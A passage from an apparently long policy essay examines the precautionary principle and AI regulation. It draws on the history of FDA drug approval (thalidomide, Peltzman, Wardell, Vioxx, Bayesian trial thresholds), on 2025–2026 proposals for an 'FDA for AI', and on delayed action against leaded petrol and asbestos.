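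A rule against anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would also forbid a ban on AI, because the ban could conceivably cause a war. An official could instead count only dangers supported by experiments. Suppose tests show that a model gives real help in making a deadly virus, and no comparable evidence shows that withholding the model would be catastrophic. The narrower rule then supports a restriction without also forbidding it. If the developer can remove the dangerous ability for less than it would cost to withhold the model, removing it is more efficient.

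This answers Manson when the evidence is much stronger on one side. If there is good evidence of catastrophe on both sides, the official has to keep raising the standard of evidence until only one danger meets it, and may end up ignoring both. Efficiency also only compares precautions with each other, so it doesn't show that the cheapest one is worth its cost.

Some critics doubt that any precise version of the principle can work. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses Martin Peterson's mathematical argument that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule. One way around this is to treat the principle as a rule about which arguments are acceptable. The Rio wording can be read this way, since it excludes one argument for delay and leaves the decision open.

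In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein himself defended a principle of taking special precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. But he still thinks maximin is usually "a terrible idea" for regulation, as he wrote in *Maximin* (2020). For example, a country might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and eliminating even one might leave no money for lesser disasters that were 90% likely. In his 2024 essay on uncertainty, he therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. He thinks regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

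Sunstein ends that essay by endorsing "strong protective measures" against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is a surprising conclusion from the principle's best-known critic. His main argument for it is that people will sleep better. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains". These positions are compatible only if the strong measures stop short of eliminating the risk.

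Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued in 2014 for limiting the precautionary principle to *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through an entire system and can't be undone. Their main reason is that small chances of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of causing human extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 50 generations of AI would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. Surviving many generations wouldn't show that the next one was safe, and the profits from earlier ones would be useless after extinction.

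This is a good reason to treat a loss of control differently from a faulty loan program. But the calculation assumes that the risk never falls, whereas developers may learn from each generation of AI how to make the next one safer. Other risks of ruin add up too, so if AI would reduce the yearly chance of an all-out nuclear war, each year without AI would add to the total risk. Taleb's group applied their argument to genetically modified crops, an example that now looks badly out of date to Sunstein.

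### Would restricting AI cost little?

Gardiner's principle adds little to the debate about everyday harms, because officials can compare costs and benefits in the ordinary way. For example, auditors can estimate how often a hiring program discriminates, and although the harm is serious, a company can correct the program and compensate the people it rejected.

Loss of control fits his conditions better. Nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, and human extinction is plainly unacceptable. There is also some reason to think the threat is realistic. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many experts took the danger seriously, but not how likely they thought it was.

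The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about what they would lose by being cautious. Gardiner thinks climate policy meets it, because the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy. Sunstein disagrees, because higher energy prices would push people into poverty. He also thinks the potential losses from restricting AI are too large to ignore.

The answer depends on the restriction. A reporting duty or a month of testing before release would sacrifice only a small share of AI's benefits, so it easily meets the condition. A pause of a year or two would only delay most of the benefits, but some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI might have helped to find. Whether that loss is small enough depends on how likely the pause is to prevent a disaster, which is the probability that the principle was meant to do without. A permanent ban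 fails the condition, unless one agrees with Jonathan Aldred that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them.

Gardiner's argument also depends on caution guaranteeing an acceptable result. In his example, the worst that can happen under option B is a slap on the wrist. If one country pauses AI development and others carry on, the worst outcome is still a loss of control, so maximin no longer gives a clear reason to prefer pausing. Gardiner's principle therefore supports cheap precautions that work locally, and perhaps an enforceable international pause, much more clearly than a costly pause by one country.

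### How each side uses the principle

Opponents of AI regulation often present such regulation as an application of the strong version of the precautionary principle. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, criticised policies that treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, to allow before it is proven safe, or to allow without strict regulation. ITIF argued that such policies would make AI worse, more expensive and slower to develop, and would weaken countries competing with China. It proposed an *innovation principle* instead, which holds that most new technologies benefit society and pose modest risks, so governments should encourage them and add guardrails where necessary.

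This claim about most technologies is a good reason to assume that a new scheduling app is harmless, but a much weaker reason to assume the same about a model with abilities that no earlier system had. If 99 innovations each gain society $1 billion and the hundredth loses it $1 trillion, society loses $901 billion overall even though most of the innovations were beneficial. ITIF's principle does allow guardrails, however, so someone could accept both it and the Rio Declaration and support the same safety test under either. Kaivanto combines the two principles by using the error-cost ratio to decide which one applies.

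The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends *permissionless innovation*, the view that governments should let people try new technologies unless there is a strong case that serious harm will follow. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that nearly every version of the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". This is a reasonable description of the Wingspread Statement, but the Rio Declaration has no rule about the burden of proof. Courts presume innocence because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Thierer's comparison with a trial also assumes that it is worse to restrict a safe AI system than to release a dangerous one, which is what the two sides disagree about.

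European law applies a more moderate form of the principle. The European Commission's 2000 guidance calls for proportionate measures and for examining costs and benefits. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the European Union's AI Act to the principle. The Act requires developers to test "high-risk" applications before selling them and places lighter duties on lower-risk ones. AEI argues that this approach suited older data-analysis systems but poorly suits large language models, and it would prefer rules for specific uses.

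Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, by contrast, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk. Because many treaties on the environment and public health contain the precautionary principle, they conclude that it has become a general principle of international law. They argue that experts' warnings about AI meet the Rio standard of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, an international tribunal treated precaution as part of a state's duty of care, which applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they appeal to the right to life, which would let human rights courts hear such claims.

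The law is not settled enough to support this argument. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. They also cite a legal scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment. They want developers to bear the burden of proof, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River.

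Druzin and colleagues also dispute legal scholar John McGinnis's argument that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not. They compare this with early arguments for delay on climate change. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations replied to people who wanted conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." This is a strong answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show how much a government should give up to avoid the danger. Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein's earlier work to argue that catastrophic risks call for cost-effective measures rather than a full cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein's 2024 essay supports them less, because it recommends a rough cost-benefit analysis even when nobody knows the probabilities.

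If a court accepted the legal argument, it would probably find a duty to take reasonable care. One government might try to satisfy that duty by requiring companies to report their safety tests, and another by negotiating a treaty to halt frontier development. The court would still have to decide how much protection was enough.

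## What did slower and faster drug approval cost?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works. The Wingspread participants wanted to place the same burden of proof on new technology in general. The FDA has made hundreds of these decisions, some quickly and some slowly, so economists can estimate the harm its caution caused. Much of their work concerns *approval lag*, which is how long a regulator's review delays a useful product, and the harm to people who needed the product during that time.

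### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

From the late 1950s, doctors in Europe gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, and thousands of babies were born with missing or malformed limbs. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought its maker hadn't tested it properly. But *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that 1,200 American doctors received 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 people. Ten women who took the drug had deformed babies. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that it was experimental.

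Since 1938, manufacturers had needed to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it unless the FDA objected within a fixed time. In 1962, Congress also required them to prove, with well-controlled studies, that a drug was effective. It removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over trials on people.

Thalidomide is an odd argument for some of these changes, because the old law had kept it off the market and a company could have proved that it worked as a sedative. The demand for proof of effectiveness came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on this complaint without the scandal. The new control over trials, however, did address how the ten American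 babies were harmed.

Proving that a drug works takes a lot of effort. The manufacturer Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page report for a new product in 1938, a 430-page report for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Did the law do more harm than good?

Sam Peltzman, an economist, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether something other than the law had caused the fall, he used data from before the law to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the drug market. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the law for the whole shortfall.

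The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on how many of them would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, sales of a new drug would have dropped as they learned from experience. Sales of the drugs introduced before 1962 mostly held up, so he concluded that few doctors had been fooled. He estimated that the missing drugs cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year, and that weaker competition cost them another $50 million. Consumers saved at most $150 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on everything Americans spent on medicines.

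At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that a drug's sales don't show its scientific value. This is a good objection because many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless pill for years and be pleased with the results. Seidman notes that doctors seldom learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, which the 1962 law required.

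Peltzman had tried to meet this objection by also looking at expert opinion. He used the American Medical Association's reviews to count the drugs that experts considered ineffective or unproven, and found 8 among 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 2 among 94 from 1964–70. He declined to conclude that the share of bad drugs had fallen, because there was about a 7% chance of seeing such a difference by luck. That seems too dismissive, since the figures are fairly good evidence that the law screened out some bad drugs. But they don't answer his main criticism, because he estimated that Americans had been wasting only about $17 million a year on each year's new drugs, much less than they lost when good drugs failed to appear.

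The FDA replied that the number of *important* new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's list depended on subjective judgments and that an unpublished version showed a significant change. An economist who worked for a government review panel later found that the evidence didn't support any firm conclusion about the law's overall effect on consumers.

The estimate also leaves out safety, which Peltzman examined in a separate study. He weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major cures, and suggested that Americans would be better off accepting more disasters in return for faster progress. Seidman calls this analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

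### The comparison with Britain

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States was well behind Britain, which had less demanding rules. He reviewed the medical evidence for most of the drugs that only Britain had and generally concluded that Americans should have had them too. Most American doctors had never heard of these drugs, which British doctors considered important. Britain had suffered somewhat more from side effects, but Wardell thought the harm was small and concluded that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" from its caution.

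Wardell's data also provide a check on Peltzman's model. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, and in 1966–71 only 0.52 times as many, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66% for the later period. The British comparison supports a large effect, though perhaps a smaller one than he claimed. Peltzman thought this comparison understated the damage, because companies that sold drugs in both countries might abandon a drug in both if American testing cost too much.

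Two of the missing drugs were practolol and oxprenolol, which treat heart conditions. Americans could get a similar drug, propranolol, but it was unsuitable for some patients with asthma, who might have been able to take the British drugs. Doctors discovered further side effects of the two drugs after British patients started taking them. So the delay deprived some Americans of a useful treatment and spared others from harm nobody had foreseen.

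In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans weren't missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this was almost true by definition, since the FDA rarely considered a drug "known to be safe and effective" until it was ready to approve it. The director of the FDA's drug bureau took the statement back a year later.

Not all of the lag came from the law. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new heart drugs. Several of its staff told Seidman that one official had the power to block them, distrusted everything the companies said and thought there were already enough drugs. The FDA reorganised the department, and by 1974 Wardell said it had "improved markedly". The harm a law does can therefore depend a great deal on who administers it, so it is risky to use the FDA's worst years to estimate the harm another approval system would do.

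Peltzman wanted to repeal the 1962 law. Wardell wanted to keep regulating drugs but release them earlier, at first only to doctors and hospitals that could monitor patients closely.

### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return the FDA promised to decide on most applications within a year, and later within ten months. Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so this was a test of faster review without weaker standards.

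*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that faster review cost at most 56,000. The upper limit on harm attributes to faster review all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, and assumes that those drugs helped nobody. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit was two and a half times this upper limit.

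The result is less certain than it looks. The researchers estimated the economic value of getting drugs sooner, partly from sales, and converted the money into life-years rather than counting patients whose lives the faster review had saved. Senator Nelson's objection to Peltzman also applies here. The upper limit also leaves out harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on the market. In another summary of the evidence, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $16.6 billion, which leaves a much narrower margin in the worst case.

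Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether the deadlines made reviewers rush. They reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had a 14% chance of later leaving the market for safety reasons or needing a black box warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3% for other drugs.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *Last-minute drugs less safe*, the FDA's own data showed more withdrawals among the deadline drugs, but too few to be statistically significant. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported his corrected figures, which showed safety problems with 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. At the lower rate, about four of the deadline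 drugs would have had problems instead of about 13.

Carpenter and three colleagues published a larger study in 2012, but the dispute continued. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear errors and ignored other obvious differences between the drugs that might explain the result. For example, a drug with ambiguous trial results might take reviewers until the deadline to assess and also be more dangerous. Carpenter's figures are a reason to worry about deadlines, but they don't prove that rushing caused the harm.

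They are also weak evidence against fast approval in general. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, the original study found that the deadline drugs did worse than both drugs approved earlier and drugs that missed the deadline. If rushing was the problem, the FDA could have reduced it by hiring even more reviewers or allowing extra time for difficult cases.

### Vioxx

Vioxx was one of the drugs approved at its deadline. Merck introduced the painkiller in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

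This is difficult to reconcile with Philipson and colleagues' upper limit of 56,000 life-years lost to all the withdrawn drugs together. If the cases shortened patients' lives by an average of just one year, Vioxx alone would have taken between 88,000 and 140,000 life-years. The higher figure would cancel out the lowest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

But faster review wasn't responsible for all of this. A large trial that came out in 2000, after Vioxx was on sale, found more heart attacks among patients taking it than among those taking an older painkiller. The FDA might still have approved the drug if it had spent another few months on the earlier trials. More lives were probably lost because Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after this warning.

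### Matching the standard to the disease

Besides being too strict or too lax overall, the FDA can be too strict about drugs for one disease and too lax about drugs for another.

The FDA usually wants a trial that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Statisticians call approving a useless drug a type I error, because a drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug doesn't work. This can be confusing, since a regulator who mistakenly permits a drug is underreacting. "Mistaken approval" and "mistaken rejection" are clearer terms.

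*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) argues that the 2.5% limit should vary with the severity of the disease. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) rate harm to a patient from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). They rate the side effects of an approved but useless drug at 0.07 for every disease. They rate the harm of rejecting an effective drug, which leaves patients with the disease, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer scores low because most patients live with it for a long time and already have treatments.

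They assume that half of all new drugs work. The earlier cutoff formula then gives the best passing score for a trial, d′/2 + ln(R)/d′. d′ measures how well the trial separates effective drugs from useless ones, and increases with the number of patients. Since a high score now counts in favour of approval, R is the cost of a mistaken approval divided by the cost of a mistaken rejection.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients taking the drug and 1,027 taking a placebo, which gives a d′ of 2.83:

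cutoff = 2.83/2 + ln(0.07/0.71)/2.83 = 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60

For prostate cancer, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, which gives a d′ of 4.34:

cutoff = 4.34/2 + ln(0.07/0.05)/4.34 = 2.17 + 0.08 = 2.25

The usual 2.5% limit corresponds to a cutoff of 1.96. It is therefore too strict for the first disease and slightly too lax for the second. Montazerhodjat and Lo's exact results are:

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
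|---|---|---|
| **Harm per patient from a mistaken approval** | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| **Harm per patient from a mistaken rejection** | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| **Chance that a useless drug passes** | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| **Chance that an effective drug fails** | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

For pancreatic cancer patients, the FDA's usual cutoff would be worse than accepting a 28% chance of approving a useless drug. If the FDA applied that cutoff to the same trial, it would reject about 19% of effective drugs instead of 1.2%, and the expected harm from wrong decisions would be almost five times as high.

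The answer depends on the assumption that half of new drugs work. If only one in ten did, the same trial should still let through about 8% of useless drugs, more than three times the usual limit. A lower standard could itself reduce the share of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test drugs that are unlikely to work. The model also ignores what patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

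The FDA already treats serious diseases differently in some ways. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, finds that over half of the products had a special designation or went through a faster pathway. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published rules for these programmes about changing the 2.5% limit. A January 2026 blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, notes that even the FDA's new guidance on Bayesian trials begins with a method for controlling the rate of mistaken approvals.

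### Who gets the blame

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill ten. If the FDA approves it, the ten victims and their grieving families can be identified, and a lawyer can trace the deaths to a particular official's decision. If the FDA rejects it, 1,000 people a year die of the disease they already had. Their families may never learn that the drug existed, and nobody can say which patients it would have saved.

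Officials respond to this difference. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held too many hearings on drug approvals to count, but that his staff couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a deserved medal for holding back thalidomide, but an official who approves a good drug six months early can't expect the same recognition.

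Critics of the FDA therefore argue that approval systems are biased towards caution. *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, in Communications of the ACM, extends the argument to AI. It cites the ulcer drug misoprostol and attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the drug's late approval in the 1980s.

Officials also face pressure to approve drugs. When the FDA reorganised its heart-drug reviewers, eleven of its scientists complained that managers harassed anyone who questioned a drug's safety. A later investigation found that managers had set out to "neutralize" reviewers hostile to the industry. People waiting for a drug can also attract political attention. Seidman mentions evidence that interest from Congress helped get L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, approved.

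The bias can also lead to too little protection. Seidman observes that governments spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer. Public sympathy goes to victims people can identify, whether too much or too little caution harmed them. A patient who dies waiting for a cure that AI might have found is hard to identify, but so is a job applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejected, and future victims of a loss of control over AI can't testify before Congress. The FDA's record therefore doesn't show that an AI regulator would be too cautious.

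### How much is AI like a drug?

Drug approval works partly because a trial can measure one definite result, such as how many patients are alive after five years. The FDA can do something similar for AI with a single medical use, and had approved over 800 such devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). The old approval lag may have returned for these devices. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States. This comparison resembles Wardell's first step, counting the missing products, but lacks his second step of checking whether they were any good.

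A general-purpose model has no single result to measure, so a regulator would have to decide which of its abilities to test and how much each mattered. The FDA is looking for another method even for medical devices based on generative AI. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency may judge these devices by their competence, much as examiners judge doctors.

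Drugs also mostly endanger the people who take them. This matters in the Bayesian analysis because a patient with pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept a high risk that a drug is useless in return for a chance to live. Thalidomide was one exception, since the babies suffered most. With frontier AI, the danger is normally to other people. A model's customers get most of its benefits directly, while the victims of a cyberattack or a loss of control may never have used it. The customers' willingness to take the risk is weak evidence about whether everyone else should have to.

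A company can stop selling a dangerous drug, as Merck did with Vioxx, although that doesn't undo the harm already done to patients. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off even faster. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people will have copies that it can't recall. A recall also wouldn't help much against a system that nobody could readily stop.

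Regulators know roughly how often they approve drugs that turn out to be unsafe. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of the drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and it cites 2.9% for the United States. Nobody has a comparable figure for frontier models, so the drug record is a better guide to what an AI approval system would cost than to how much harm it would prevent.

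### An "FDA for AI"

Supporters of drug-style approval emphasise the evidence it produces. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, considers "Do we need an FDA for AI?" too crude a question, but argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to do research to get them approved. Seidman offers some support for this, reporting that drug companies made bigger claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States. Peltzman gives the 1962 law little credit for this knowledge in his estimate.

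*Certified Safe* recommends that governments seriously consider an approval system for frontier models, but take several preparatory steps first. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

The idea briefly reached the White House. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order allowing new models to be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) objected the same day that waiting for approval had held back promising medicines and would hold back AI too.

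That objection is partly right. Peltzman's and Wardell's work suggests that the harm was considerable. But after 1992 the FDA reduced the delay by hiring more staff while still requiring proof, so some of the harm came from slow review rather than from review itself. Extra reviewers don't make the tests cheaper, though, and for AI the expense of testing could burden a small company more than a large one.

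The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker than Hassett had described. It asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, and doesn't require a licence (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). An earlier version allowed 90 days (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). That version was also voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* argues that the comparison with the FDA never fitted it. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, welcomed the final order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (quoted in NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

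A voluntary 30-day review can't cause anything like the old drug lag. It also lacks the power Kelsey used to keep thalidomide off the market, because under a voluntary system the drug's maker could have ignored her and sold it. The short deadline could also be a problem if the government has too few experts to finish reviews in time, as Carpenter suspected had happened at the FDA.

Even a compulsory system modelled on the FDA would leave a gap if it checked AI models only before they went on sale. That timing works for drugs because an unapproved drug does no harm in a laboratory freezer, but a loss of control could begin while a developer was still using a model internally. A regulator would therefore have to examine the model before the company's own staff used it.

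## What did late action on lead, asbestos and ozone loss cost?

The FDA's record mostly shows the harm done by caution. The best-known evidence on the harm done by acting too late comes from *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of 14 histories of hazards that governments were slow to control. The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental evidence to the European Union, published the collection and followed it with a second volume in 2013.

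The agency chose its cases to draw lessons from them, so they don't show how often governments underreact. All 14 cases in the first volume were underreactions, and many of the people who wrote them had taken part in the disputes they described. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless restriction but found none they thought suitable. The second volume has a chapter on false alarms, but most of its other cases are underreactions too. The histories are still good evidence of how an underreaction happens and how much harm it can do.

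### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted a fuel additive to stop engine "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. In 1922, a year before the fuel went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the head of the service asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

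In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol. The government's Bureau of Mines then published animal tests that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the additive's maker, the Ethyl Corporation, had the right to approve drafts of the report. This account comes from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Herbert Needleman was a lead researcher whom the industry had attacked for years, so he isn't a neutral historian, but much of the account rests on letters and official records.

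At a Public Health Service conference in May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Other scientists wanted the companies to prove that the fuel was safe. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died.

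Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive while a committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors funded all the research on the additive. People could reasonably disagree about whether to ban the fuel in 1926, but it is much harder to defend dropping a cheap follow-up study after the committee had explained why it was needed.

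Cars could have run without leaded petrol, because alcohol also prevents engine knock. In 1933 the US Navy found that petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. A Midwestern alcohol blend sold for the same price as leaded petrol in the 1930s, although dealers paid an extra penny to handle it.

Lead companies had paid for the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, the industry's main scientist. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and harmless at those levels. He later found lead in Mexican villagers and took this as confirmation. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had no unexposed group. Patterson and his colleagues found that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. After Patterson refused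 research money from Ethyl, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors decided in 1970 to put in its new cars. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. The EPA estimated this would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, but an industry advertisement put the figure at a million. Ethyl and DuPont, another manufacturer, sued and finally lost in 1976. Over the next four years the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

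Other countries took longer. Six still allowed leaded petrol in January 2011, according to Andersen and Clubb's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, the subject of *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*.

### Putting a price on lost IQ

Lead damages children's brains at doses that cause no obvious symptoms. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how much lead had lowered Americans' IQs. They used blood tests of young children from national surveys to work out how many people had grown up with each level of lead, then applied published estimates of the IQ loss at each level. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of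 2.6 each, and that those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9.

The total includes lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, though the researchers consider petrol the main source of exposure from the 1940s to the late 1980s. They inferred blood lead levels before 1976, when national blood tests began, from sales of leaded petrol. The Nation (2000) looked at petrol alone and estimated that it had exposed about 68 million young American children to toxic levels of lead.

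If everyone's IQ fell by five points, the share of people below 70, a common cutoff for intellectual disability, would roughly double, from 2.3% to 4.8%. The lead industry dismissed a loss of that size as insignificant.

Economists put a money value on such losses by estimating how much less the affected children will earn. Andersen and Clubb count each lost IQ point as 2% to 3% of lifetime income. Most of that income is decades away, so economists *discount* it, counting future money as worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 1.4% a year, $1,000 earned in 30 years is worth about $660 now, but at 10% it is worth about $57.

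At a 1.4% discount rate, each gram of lead that cars emitted in cities did about €1.50 of damage. Petrol contained about a gram per litre until the 1970s, so Andersen and Clubb put the total at 4% to 6% of European countries' GDP every year. An American study that used a 10% rate estimated 8 cents per gram (in 1983 dollars), and a European study with no discounting estimated €5.90. People who agree about the medical evidence can therefore disagree widely about the cost of doing nothing. The case for removing lead didn't depend on the rate, however. The EPA's economic analysis used the 10% rate, which makes harm to children look small, and still helped persuade the Reagan administration to remove the lead.

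The estimate of 4% to 6% leaves out heart disease in adults, and including it would raise the figure. But some of what a person gains from a higher IQ may come from beating other people to a good job. If so, adding up everyone's lost earnings overstates the loss to the whole country.

Deaths are also difficult to price. European officials have valued a death from air pollution at about €1 million, less than a death in a road accident, because most of the people air pollution kills are old. When American officials proposed a similar adjustment, the public objected to a "senior death discount". Andersen and Clubb report that one European study put the annual cost of air pollution at €276 billion when it counted lost years of life and €427 billion when it counted deaths.

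### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope, the particles were sharp and jagged like glass. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said that nine men from his workroom had died at around the age of thirty. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that nobody checked this story. The doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now taking more care over dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but British officials still thought there was too little evidence to act.

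In 1898, Deane's report justified counting the sick workers but not banning asbestos, since nobody knew how many were ill. She had written that only reliable death statistics would be convincing proof. Two officials finally examined 363 workers for a 1930 report, which found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and officials brought just two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

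In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Turner Brothers asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his results. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Some of the victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos was the cause, but Britain didn't ban every type until 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do so.

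The delay had some respectable defenders, including the medical journal The Lancet, which argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos prevented fires, and asbestos brake linings saved lives on the road. But many American oil refineries had used mineral wool as insulation since the 1940s, so it was often fairer to compare asbestos with mineral wool than with nothing.

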